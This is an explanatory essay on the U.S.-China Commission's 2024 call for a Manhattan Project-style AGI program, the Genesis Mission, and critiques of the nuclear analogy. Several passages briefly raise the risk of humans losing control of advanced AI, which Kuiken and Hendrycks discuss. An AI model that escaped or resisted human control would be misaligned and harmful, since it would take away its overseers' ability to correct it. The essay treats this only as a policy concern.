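Thierer and Cruz wanted Congress to stop regulators from slowing AI companies down. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked Congress for a much more expensive policy, under which the government would pay leading AI companies to build AGI and give those companies' orders priority over other customers'.

### The text of the recommendation

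The recommendation is fewer than 150 words long. The Commission asked Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and named two specific actions. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It would also direct the secretary of defense to assign a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem to give the project national priority.

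Federal agencies normally buy things with money that Congress provides one year at a time. This works for office software, but a data center takes years to build and pay for, and a company may not start one unless a customer commits for more than a year. A multiyear contract makes that commitment, and if the government withdraws early, it usually owes the company a cancellation fee.

### How a DX rating works

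The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under these rules, the government can give a national defense order one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both.

A supplier that receives a DX order has ten working days to accept or reject it. It must normally accept, even if other customers then have to wait, but it may refuse a buyer who will not meet its usual price and terms. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

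Suppose a manufacturer has promised its next ten transformers to an electric utility and then receives a DX order for ten from an AI data center. If it cannot make all twenty in time, it must fill the data center's order first. The manufacturer's steel supplier must also put steel for that order ahead of its other customers' orders.

The Pentagon uses DO ratings routinely and reserves DX for a few programs, such as the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. In 2007 it gave a DX rating to a program for armored trucks that protected soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs. The Commission's request was much broader, because the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include chips, cables, cooling equipment and power plants.

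Such a broad rating would have made DX less useful. All DX orders rank equally, and when two conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. AI companies would therefore still have competed for scarce equipment with one another and with the submarine program. A rating also does not create new supply, and American law does not bind the factories in Taiwan where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips. The rating would probably have helped most with electrical equipment and construction inside the United States.

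### What the Commission left open

The Commission did not specify a funding amount, lead agency or deadline. It set no safety conditions and did not say whether the work would be secret or who would own the result. It also gave no test for deciding when a company had built AGI.

Some of these gaps are normal for an advisory body, because congressional committees would have had to turn the idea into a bill. The Commission may also have discussed secrecy in a classified annex, which it can attach to a report. But the gaps on ownership and safety are more serious. Under the same contracts, the government could buy access to a company's model like any other customer or pay for a system that only the government controls, and "acquiring" could describe either arrangement.

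Contracts would also have been a natural place for safety rules. A government that pays for a system can require tests before accepting delivery, without passing a law for the whole industry. The Commission did not propose such conditions, though it could have done so even as Washington turned against regulation.

### Two standards in one definition

The Commission's definition of AGI has two parts. The systems would equal or exceed "human capabilities" in every kind of mental work, and they would also "surpass the sharpest human minds", whatever the task.

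These are different standards. A system that did every mental task as well as an ordinary adult would meet only the first. Even a system that equaled the best expert in every field would fail the second, because it would match the sharpest minds without surpassing them. A system that met the second standard would be close to superintelligence. The first standard is also unclear, since "human capabilities" could mean those of an average accountant or of the best one in the country.

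The difference matters because officials running the program would have to decide when to stop funding it and whether China had reached the goal first. They might declare success under the lower standard while China kept working toward something far more powerful, or keep funding the program under the higher one for years after AI could do most people's jobs. A model that outperformed every mathematician but misread simple diagrams would meet neither standard, although its military and economic value could be enormous.

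MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted the definition with "usurp" where the Commission's published summary has "surpass". Usurping the sharpest minds would mean taking their place, which is different from surpassing them. The Commission's staff repeated both standards in their March 2026 paper *Two Loops* without resolving the conflict.

### How the commissioners explained it

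Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, had been Schumer's national security adviser. In early 2025 he told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He said the program would work through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program "were all contracts with industry". The Commission had left the program's details to the executive branch.

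Contractors did much of the work on both, so Kuiken's description is partly right. But it leaves out that the Army directed the wartime contractors and that the government owned the main plants and the bombs. If the shared feature is contracts with industry, the comparison fits almost any large federal purchase, including highways and fighter jets.

Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability, and that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He acknowledged "risks along the way" that people would have to confront.

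Kuiken's reply would be a good answer if the question were which government should control AGI, but the interviewer had asked whether anyone could. Who owns a system matters a great deal if the owner can control it, but otherwise an American owner may be no better off than a Chinese one. A race leaves less time to find out whether a system will do what its owner wants. Kuiken also assumed that the government would have the capability, although a contract might leave it with the company.

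Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government. When the report came out, he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He considered energy supply a major bottleneck and suggested faster permits for data centers as one way the government could help. Trump ordered faster permits in July 2025, but this was a much smaller step than a wartime program and did not require Congress to create one.

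Kuiken's argument did not depend on Helberg's claim. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This is reasonable advice for a government that would have little time to recover from a surprise. But someone who assumes a hidden Chinese advance can explain away any lack of evidence for one, as many Americans did with the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s.

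### Lovely's criticism and a reply

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely objected to the recommendation on the day the Commission published it. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending the program, and none offered evidence for Helberg's claim that China was racing to build AGI. China had declared in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Lovely pointed out that this was not the same as trying to build AGI.

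Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report, which referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". He thought these errors, along with the confused definition of AGI, showed that the Commission lacked the expertise to propose a national mobilization. He compared its claims about China to claims about the missile gap.

One reader replied that Lovely's own evidence was weak, because an official statement from 2017 could not show what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024, and people could recognize the importance of AGI without knowing the names of chatbots. But the reader agreed that China had probably not been racing so far, and warned that American hostility could lead it to start. The reader wanted any call for a race to include a promise to share the benefits with the world.

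Lovely replied that the errors were factual and that any informed reviewer would have caught them. He also thought the Commission's failure to find any sign of a race by China was fairly convincing evidence that China was not racing.

Lovely was right that the Commission had to support its claim. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Leland Miller describes the annual report as "evidence-based" and says the staff often object when commissioners want to make a claim without evidence. The AGI proposal does not seem to have met that standard, at least in public. But Lovely went too far in treating the Commission's silence as evidence about China. The Commission received classified briefings, and it would not have disclosed a secret Chinese program in a public document.

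The reader's point about the importance of AGI holds whatever China is doing. It supports having a government policy on AGI, which might mean funding research, setting safety rules or negotiating with China. Justifying a race with China would require a further argument.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump's officials used the Manhattan Project comparison before they had a program to go with it. In early 2025, on a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". His department runs the national laboratories, several of which, including Oak Ridge, date from the wartime project, so he had an institutional reason to like the comparison.

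On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order describes it as a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that Wright also compared it to Apollo. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called it the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project".

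The mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI. Under the order, the Energy Department would connect its supercomputers to the government's scientific data and train models on it. It would also build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to test hypotheses and run experiments. Some experiments would take place in automated laboratories, and the results could help train better models.

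The Energy Department also had to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. It had 90 days to identify the computing resources it could use, 120 to choose the first datasets and 240 to review its capacity for AI-directed experiments.

The mission differs from the Commission's proposal on almost every point:

| | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission order |
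|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI before China | Faster scientific research |
| Main participants | AI, cloud and data center companies | Energy Department laboratories and outside partners |
| Money | Multiyear funding, no amount given | None |
| Ownership | Not specified | A government-run platform, with rules on inventions to follow |
| Secrecy | Not specified | Classification rules and vetting of outside users |
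| First deadline | None | Within months |

The Genesis Mission has a less ambitious goal than the Commission's program, but its tasks are clearer. Officials can check whether the department has listed its computers or run an automated experiment, whereas under the Commission's definition they would have argued about whether a company had built AGI.

The mission's leaders wanted both to control access to data and to keep research open, and these aims may conflict. The order requires "uniform and stringent" procedures for access to data. But in an article for the journal Science, Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with the data and code open to public scrutiny. They also wanted research institutions and funding agencies to encourage open-source models. The department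 can publish work on battery materials and restrict work on weapons, but many subjects fall between the two.

Biology is one of these subjects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that models and automated laboratories could speed up drug development but also make it easier to produce dangerous pathogens. When Trump signed the order, the government had not finished revising its rules on risky biological research, including its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Sokhansanj and Arnold think the mission is a good opportunity for officials to finish this work. They also warn that federal rules, which clearly cover research the government funds, may not cover a private scientist who uses a federal model in a separate laboratory.

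### The mission's money and results

An executive order cannot provide new money, so the mission began with funds Congress had already approved. Sokhansanj and Arnold identify $150 million that the July 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department for "transformational artificial intelligence models". The money was available through September 2026. Congress wanted part of the work to produce "self-improving" models for purposes such as chip design and new energy technology.

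In December 2025 the Energy Department announced more than $320 million in awards connected to the mission. It also signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific challenges. In late 2026, decisions on the next year's science spending were still on hold until Congress returned after the November elections.

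These are small sums for a program that officials compare to the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. They are also small compared with private spending. *Two Loops*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff paper, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025, which works out to $150 million about every four hours.

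The Energy Department's laboratories already had some of the world's fastest supercomputers, many scientists and large collections of data, and the awards do not include the cost of these. A program that coordinates existing resources can be useful without a large budget. But the order assigns specific tasks only to the Energy Department, and Sokhansanj and Arnold expect that involving other agencies will probably require action by Congress. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said Kratsios was giving speeches about Vannevar Bush, who led American science during World War II, while the government cut science funding.

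The order called for a first demonstration of the platform on at least one of the challenges within 270 days, by August 21, 2026. The department could use existing equipment, so even a successful demonstration would be a modest result. The mission's larger aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. There is no agreed way to measure either, and one year is too short to judge the attempt.

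### The Commission's reports of 2025 and 2026

The Commission did not repeat its top recommendation of 2024 in the public part of its next report. None of the 28 entries in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes a program to build AGI. The Commission did return to AI chips. It wanted Chinese customers to rent access to the most advanced ones over the internet instead of buying them, so that the United States could monitor their use.

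The Commission's nearest equivalent to the AGI program was a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption in common use. The Commission asked for significant funding, new laboratories and an institute for quantum software. It also said the United States should gain an advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science.

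The reasoning was similar to Kuiken's in 2024. The Commission wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its most advanced work. It presented this as an assumption behind the recommendation. That is an improvement on Helberg's statement about AGI, because a reader can see which part of the argument lacks public evidence.

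In the 2025 list, the Commission also specified who should own and run a proposed drone factory, a level of detail it had not given Congress about AGI. It wanted Congress to direct the Pentagon to create a factory that the government would own and a contractor would operate, the arrangement the wartime project used for its main plants. The Commission said the factory should be able to switch quickly between products and should give priority to systems that could be ready within 12 to 24 months.

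The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission may have returned to AGI in a classified annex. The second of the ten key items for 2025 in its *Recommendations* refers readers to a classified annex on "advanced technology competition" with China. When Schneider jokingly asked Kuiken to blink twice if it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken told him to look at the annex. Kuiken then mentioned the 2024 proposal, which he had worked on with Helberg and another commissioner, Cliff Sims, and said they had been "way ahead of the curve".

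By March 2026 the Commission's staff were describing the competition differently. In *Two Loops* they contrast AGI with a term in Chinese policy documents that they translate as "general AI", which refers to broadly capable systems that need not equal human intelligence. They write that Chinese policy emphasizes using AI in factories and other industries, where it generates data that can improve later models. They leave open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because it lacks chips. If they are right that China could gain a lasting advantage through widespread use, the United States could build AGI first and still lose ground in manufacturing and robotics.

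The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its next report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on November 18, 2026, with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every stage of AI production, from chips to models. The report has 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary of them, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), does not mention an AGI program.

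According to Radio Free Asia, the Commission instead wanted independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or national security work, or with sensitive personal data. Permission to use the models would expire after a fixed period. The Commission also wanted companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity that American customers need. Like the DX rating, this certification would give American AI developers an earlier claim on scarce equipment, but it would do so by limiting exports, without making any American supplier delay a domestic customer.

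### What Congress did

Congress had not created the AGI program by late 2026. The Commission's proposals are "often not acted upon", according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, an analysis by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But action did follow the Commission's second recommendation of 2024, on the duty exemption for small imports. In July 2025 Congress voted to end the exemption from 2027, and Trump suspended it for all countries that August. Officials knew exactly which rule to change, and changing it would raise revenue instead of costing money.

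Congress came closest to the AGI proposal with the $150 million for scientific AI models and a section of the annual defense law of December 2025. That section required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study very advanced AI, including AGI. The committee was to consider military uses and also risks, which the Commission's recommendation had not mentioned. Neither measure committed the country to building AGI or gave AI companies a DX rating.

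When Kuiken described the proposal as ahead of its time, Schneider replied that it had not needed government action, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism handled it for you". This is a serious objection to the funding part of the plan, since companies were already building data centers on a huge scale without the multiyear contracts that were supposed to make such projects possible. Federal priority might have delivered some equipment sooner, but lack of money was not preventing a large American effort.

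Private investment did not settle who should own the most capable systems or what safety conditions they should meet. By August 2026 policymakers were asking about public ownership for a different reason. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for lawmakers, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), discusses government shares in AI companies as a possible way to distribute the wealth that AI produces.

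## How far AI resembles the Manhattan Project

Michael Kuiken, who proposed the AGI program to the Commission, described the Manhattan Project as a set of contracts with industry. The project did use contractors, but that does little to explain how it turned a laboratory discovery into a working weapon in a few years. The government was the only customer, wanted a single product, and kept the work secret. Scientists already understood the basic physics but lacked the material for a weapon, which money and labor could produce. A successful test would show that the job was done.

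AI development in 2025 and 2026 was mostly private and commercial. Companies published part of their research, sold the results to anyone who would pay, and had no agreed end point. They most resembled the Manhattan Project in their dependence on scarce and very expensive equipment.

### One customer and one product

Energy technology attracted this comparison before AI did. In the 2000s some American policymakers wanted to solve the country's energy problems with a program like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) found two differences that limited the analogy. The Manhattan Project had answered a threat with one concrete goal, while energy research had several that sometimes conflicted, such as low cost and low pollution. The government was also the only customer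 for the bomb, whereas private buyers would decide whether a new energy technology succeeded.

AI resembles energy in both respects. Developers sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and armies, who want different things from it, and the government is one buyer among many. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the wartime plutonium plant, worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An AI company that accepted those terms for its main product would soon lose its investors.

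The energy case also shows that a federal program can fail when cheaper alternatives appear, a risk the Army never faced with the atomic bomb. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that private companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. A federal AI program that hoped to sell its models could fail in the same way if a cheaper competitor appeared, as DeepSeek did in January 2025.

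The Army also had a clear end point because it was building a definite product. The July 1945 test in New Mexico showed within seconds that the plutonium bomb worked. Japan surrendered the next month, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the Army's plants and laboratories. By contrast, competitors could dispute a company's claim to have built AGI, and the company would probably keep improving the system.

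### Secrecy and scarce materials

Few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was. The secretary of war discouraged members who asked about it from visiting its sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" in February 1944. The first cost estimate had been about $148 million through 1944. By the end of 1946, the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much.

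Secrecy also kept scientists' objections out of public debate, as an article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out. In July 1945 about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender, but it apparently never reached him.

Most leading American AI developers also keep secret their models' weights and the details of how they trained them. But competitors can test a new model the day it goes on sale, researchers can warn the public about it, and senators can question the chief executive at a hearing. A government could not impose wartime secrecy on AI without withdrawing products that customers already pay for.

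In one respect, AI needs secrecy more than the bomb did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets still had to build reactors and make their own plutonium, and they did not test a copy until 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

The shortage of materials is a better match. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that works in a bomb, and separating it from the rest required enormous factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Plutonium, the alternative fuel, hardly exists in nature, so the Army built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make it. These two sites accounted for more than four-fifths of the project's spending, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%. Leading AI companies likewise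 spend far more on chips and data centers than on researchers' salaries.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries could limit dangerous AI by tracking advanced chips, as they limited the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium. Hendrycks runs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

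The comparison is weaker on quantities. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium-235 or plutonium. AGI has no known minimum of this kind, and better methods, such as those DeepSeek used for V3, keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Control over chips can therefore slow a rival, but it is less reliable than control over uranium.

### When money can buy the result

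Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use the atomic bomb as an example to ask when a massive government program could produce AGI. They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935, because no one knew how to divide up the work. Physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932 and fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, at the end of 1938. By 1942 scientists could list most of the tasks, including separating uranium, working the metal and shaping the explosives.

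Levin and Maas call the ease of dividing a problem its "surface area". A problem with a small surface area requires a series of insights, each depending on the one before, so hiring thousands of people achieves little. As the surface area grows, more teams can work at the same time and more funding speeds up progress. The field is on a "runway" once a program the size of the Manhattan Project could finish the remaining work within several years.

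They considered three possibilities for AGI:

- Researchers still need basic discoveries before they reach the runway.
- They have already reached it, and larger versions of existing models will be enough.
- There is no runway, because everything depends on one final discovery that money cannot hurry.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the first was the most likely, partly because the people best placed to know were not spending as if AGI were close. No AI laboratory had even secured funding of several billion dollars a year, and OpenAI's GPT-3, then the most striking new language model, had cost an estimated $12 million to train. Levin and Maas also described a government program that had started too early, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. In their view, it was pursuing what people now call AGI with a very primitive idea of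 what that would take.

They proposed six signs that a field is approaching the runway. Applied to the bomb and to recent AI, the signs look roughly like this:

| Sign | The bomb in 1942 | AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the remaining problems | Short and fairly complete | None that developers agree on |
| A known return on resources | Physicists could estimate how much material a bomb needed | More computing power improves models fairly predictably, but no one knows how much AGI needs |
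| Progress that depends on equipment | Mostly | To a large extent |
| Several approaches at once | Two fuels and several ways to produce them | Many companies, mostly with similar methods |
| Quick feedback | No, because the plants took years to build | Yes in mathematics and programming, less so elsewhere |
| Insiders who commit large sums | Yes | Yes |

Pursuing several approaches saved the wartime project a great deal of time. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple bomb design they had planned for it. A small group had already been studying a harder design, so the laboratory could switch to that one for plutonium and keep the simple one for uranium. AI developers may be less protected against a similar failure because so many of them rely on large language models.

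The main advantage AI developers have over the bomb's designers is faster feedback. A program can score a mathematical answer in seconds, as one did when DeepSeek trained R1. The Army had to wait until 1945 for enough plutonium to test a single bomb.

These signs suggest that AI was much closer to the runway in 2026 than in 2020. Much of the progress came from larger models, more training and more computing power, which fits the second possibility. But high spending is weaker evidence in AI's case than it was in the bomb's. An unfinished atomic bomb is useless, so a government had to expect success to fund the work. A model that falls well short of AGI can still earn billions of dollars, so a company can invest heavily without believing that AGI is near.

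### The project's budget at today's scale

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the Manhattan Project's spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. The peak came in the 1946 fiscal year, which began two weeks before the first test. American GDP was about $31 trillion a year in late 2025. It has grown since, at an annual rate of 6.2% before inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If current GDP is about $33 trillion, a program of the same relative size would cost:

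0.4% × $33 trillion = $132 billion a year

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025, according to the estimate the Commission's staff cited. That was more than 1% of GDP, about 2.7 times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Adjusted for inflation, they spent as much as the whole project cost about every five weeks. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reported in October that "gangbuster" AI investment was still contributing a lot to economic growth.

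Levin and Maas made the same calculation in 2020 and arrived at about $80 billion a year. They thought a program of this size would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and that only a few of the richest governments could afford it. Within five years, private companies had spent several times as much.

The comparison is not exact, because the companies also use their data centers to run existing models for customers, while the Army spent its money on building the bomb. But the four companies would still have matched the wartime peak if only 38% of the $350 billion had gone toward more capable models. The conclusion also holds if spending is measured against the federal budget. The project took 1% of federal spending in its peak year, and 1% of today's federal budget is about $70 billion.

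Lack of money was therefore a poor reason for a federal AGI program in 2025. The runway finding further weakens the case for public funding, because extra money will not produce AGI soon if AI has not reached the runway, and private companies are already spending at the necessary scale if it has.

A better argument for a public program is that it could combine resources. The four companies spent an average of about $88 billion each, so a single project could have had more chips than any of them. It could also stop competitors from solving the same problems separately. But combining the companies would leave fewer independent approaches, and having several had protected the wartime project when its plutonium design failed.

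Public money could also pay for work that companies have little reason to do. A company gains from making its own model more useful, but much less from testing a competitor's model or publishing a safety method that everyone can copy. Such work would need far less than $132 billion a year. The Genesis Mission, the government's version of the Manhattan Project, began with awards worth about a quarter of 1% of that amount.

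The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were talent and steady research funding, and that China is the one applying them. The point about talent is sound, since refugees from Europe, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, were among the project's most important scientists. Steady funding is good research policy, but the Manhattan Project is an odd example of it because its budget rose very quickly and then fell just as fast.

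### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

During the war, Army officers decided who could work on the bomb, what they could tell their colleagues and which sites they could enter. After the war Congress transferred control to civilians but kept the work in government hands. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, was one of the strictest laws the United States has ever applied to a technology. A similar law for AI might look like this:

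| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| The government owns all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb | The government owns all advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most capable models |
| The government owns almost every plant that can produce fissile material | The government owns the largest data centers |
| Atomic information is secret unless officials release it, whoever discovers it | Research on advanced models is secret unless officials release it |
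| No one can patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons | No one can patent methods useful only for the most dangerous systems |

Lawyers later described atomic information under this law as "born secret", because no official had to classify it first. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States carried a maximum penalty of death. Under a similar law for AI, Meta would have needed the government's permission to release its Llama models, and an American company could not have published a paper like DeepSeek's.

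No one who made the comparison in Washington in 2025 proposed anything close to this. The Commission had asked for contracts and priority orders. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" a few weeks after Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which was far milder than this.

The government hurried to build the atomic bomb because it would be dangerous in an enemy's hands, and Congress imposed strict controls on atomic energy in 1946 for much the same reason. A speaker can invoke the Manhattan Project to call for urgency on AI without wanting similar controls. But anyone who uses AI's danger as a reason to build it faster needs to explain why that danger is not also a reason to control it.

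The best explanation is probably that government control would take much more from companies in AI than it did in atomic energy. In 1946 no company had a business based on plutonium, so public ownership took little away from anyone. Once companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, Congress let them own reactors under a government license in 1954, and the fuel in 1964. AI already had hundreds of millions of users when officials began to compare it to the bomb, so the licensing law of 1954 is a closer precedent than the law of 1946. But the order Trump signed in June 2026 ruled out even mandatory licensing of AI models.

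Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had taken the analogy much further in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicted that the government would take charge, that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He argued that a startup could not protect its work from foreign spies, that private executives should not command such a powerful technology, and that superintelligence would be too dangerous for them to manage alone.

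Private investment has weakened the part of his argument about money, but his points about spies, command and safety do not depend on that part. His version of the analogy is also more consistent than the Commission's, because he accepted that such a project would put the government in charge. Some officials have since moved closer to his position. In early 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could use the Defense Production Act against the company. He reportedly thought the law would let him obtain its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

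The 1946 law concerned only the United States. That same summer, the American government proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than designing international agreements, as it was with nuclear weapons. The events of 1946 fit the claim about urgency, since Congress acted on its own within a year of Hiroshima, while the first major treaty to limit nuclear weapons, the test ban, came only in 1963.

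### Horowitz and closed models

Ben Horowitz, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used the comparison as a criticism. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), posted on April 13, summarizes an interview in which he argued for open-source AI. According to the summary, which may not be in his own words, Biden's team "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers won over the world's users with open ones. The summary also describes hoping to keep secrets as a delusion, because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese citizens.

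The Commission saw the Manhattan Project as an example of national effort, while Horowitz saw it as an example of mistaken secrecy. The project involved both effort and secrecy, so each side could use it to support its policy.

Horowitz's version does not describe the Biden years well. OpenAI and Google had their own commercial reasons to keep their weights private, and neither Biden's order nor any other federal rule prevented Meta from publishing Llama. The summary also gives no evidence for its claim that DeepSeek runs inside "every major US company and university lab".

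The wartime history partly supports his point about secrets, since Fuchs passed on the bomb's design despite the Army's precautions. But leaks can also justify better security. Aschenbrenner thought private laboratories were so easy to spy on that the government should take over, while Horowitz concluded that American companies should publish their models. The choice depends on how much harm a published model could do, which the history of the Manhattan Project doesn't show.

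### The defense from dual use

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the nuclear comparison but not a new Manhattan Project. They accept that comparisons with electricity or the printing press are useful starting points, but object that these leave out the danger to national security. They prefer to compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which are all dual-use and could kill very large numbers of people.

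Their main evidence concerns biology and computer security. In 2025 they wrote that some AI systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on several tests of virology knowledge. They also worry that AI could help people with little skill attack power grids and water systems, which often run old software that operators cannot easily update. Answering questions about viruses is easier than making a virus in a laboratory, so the test results do not prove that an amateur could cause a pandemic. The results are still a good reason to restrict some AI abilities before it is known whether an amateur could do so.

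The argument depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a dual-use technology should spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, and that governments should restrict it if it helps attackers cause catastrophes. In their account, the balance varies, and a frequently updated web browser can withstand AI-assisted attacks better than a water system with ten-year-old software. The nuclear comparison therefore fits some uses of AI much better than others, and a rule that treated every model like plutonium would restrict many harmless models.

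Hendrycks and colleagues also take a safety standard from the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists had worried that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton considered any risk above three in a million unacceptable, and calculations put the real risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing to develop AI might instead accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of it.

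Compton's limit of three in a million was useful because physicists could calculate the energy an explosion would release and how fast the air would lose heat. AI developers have no similar theory for predicting what a much more capable model will do. They can test the model, but a test covers only the situations the testers create. The same limit would be hard to apply to AI, since no one could show that a model met it.

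Hendrycks and colleagues use the nuclear comparison throughout but reject the Commission's program, mainly because they expect China to sabotage it. They describe a desert compound where researchers, many of them Chinese citizens, would try to build superintelligence. This description resembles Los Alamos more than the Commission's text, which did not mention a desert, a compound or superintelligence by name and would have allowed companies to do the work in their existing data centers. The criticism applies better to Aschenbrenner's merged project than to a set of contracts.

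### Gibbons on sole authority

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons accepts part of the nuclear comparison but thinks it is leading AI policy in the wrong direction. She examined three aspects she considered neglected: who has command, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and the description of AI development as a Manhattan Project. She thinks they show that the government needs time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters of the Manhattan Project comparison usually conclude the opposite, that there is no time to lose.

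Gibbons begins the discussion of command with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to make the decision. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with the current policy.

Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in AI companies, where one chief executive can decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. But she notes that a missile kills people within half an hour of launch, while a released model does harm only when someone misuses it, perhaps months later and in ways the company did not foresee. There is also no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful technology that the public can use and improve.

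Her argument is a problem for anyone who wants the government to take over AI to give it a proper chain of command. The American chain of command for nuclear weapons ends with one person, the president. A national AI project on the same model would move the decision from several chief executives to the president, which would make it more accountable to voters but concentrate power even further. Shared authority would address her concern better. For example, a rule could require an independent body to approve the release of the most capable models.

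### Tooze on private origins

The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison because of who builds AI and who pays for it. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, also argues that historical analogies tend to reassure people because they already know how the story ended. People who talk about the Manhattan Project usually think of brilliant scientists and victory, and less often of Hiroshima. He worries that this makes them underestimate how new their situation is.

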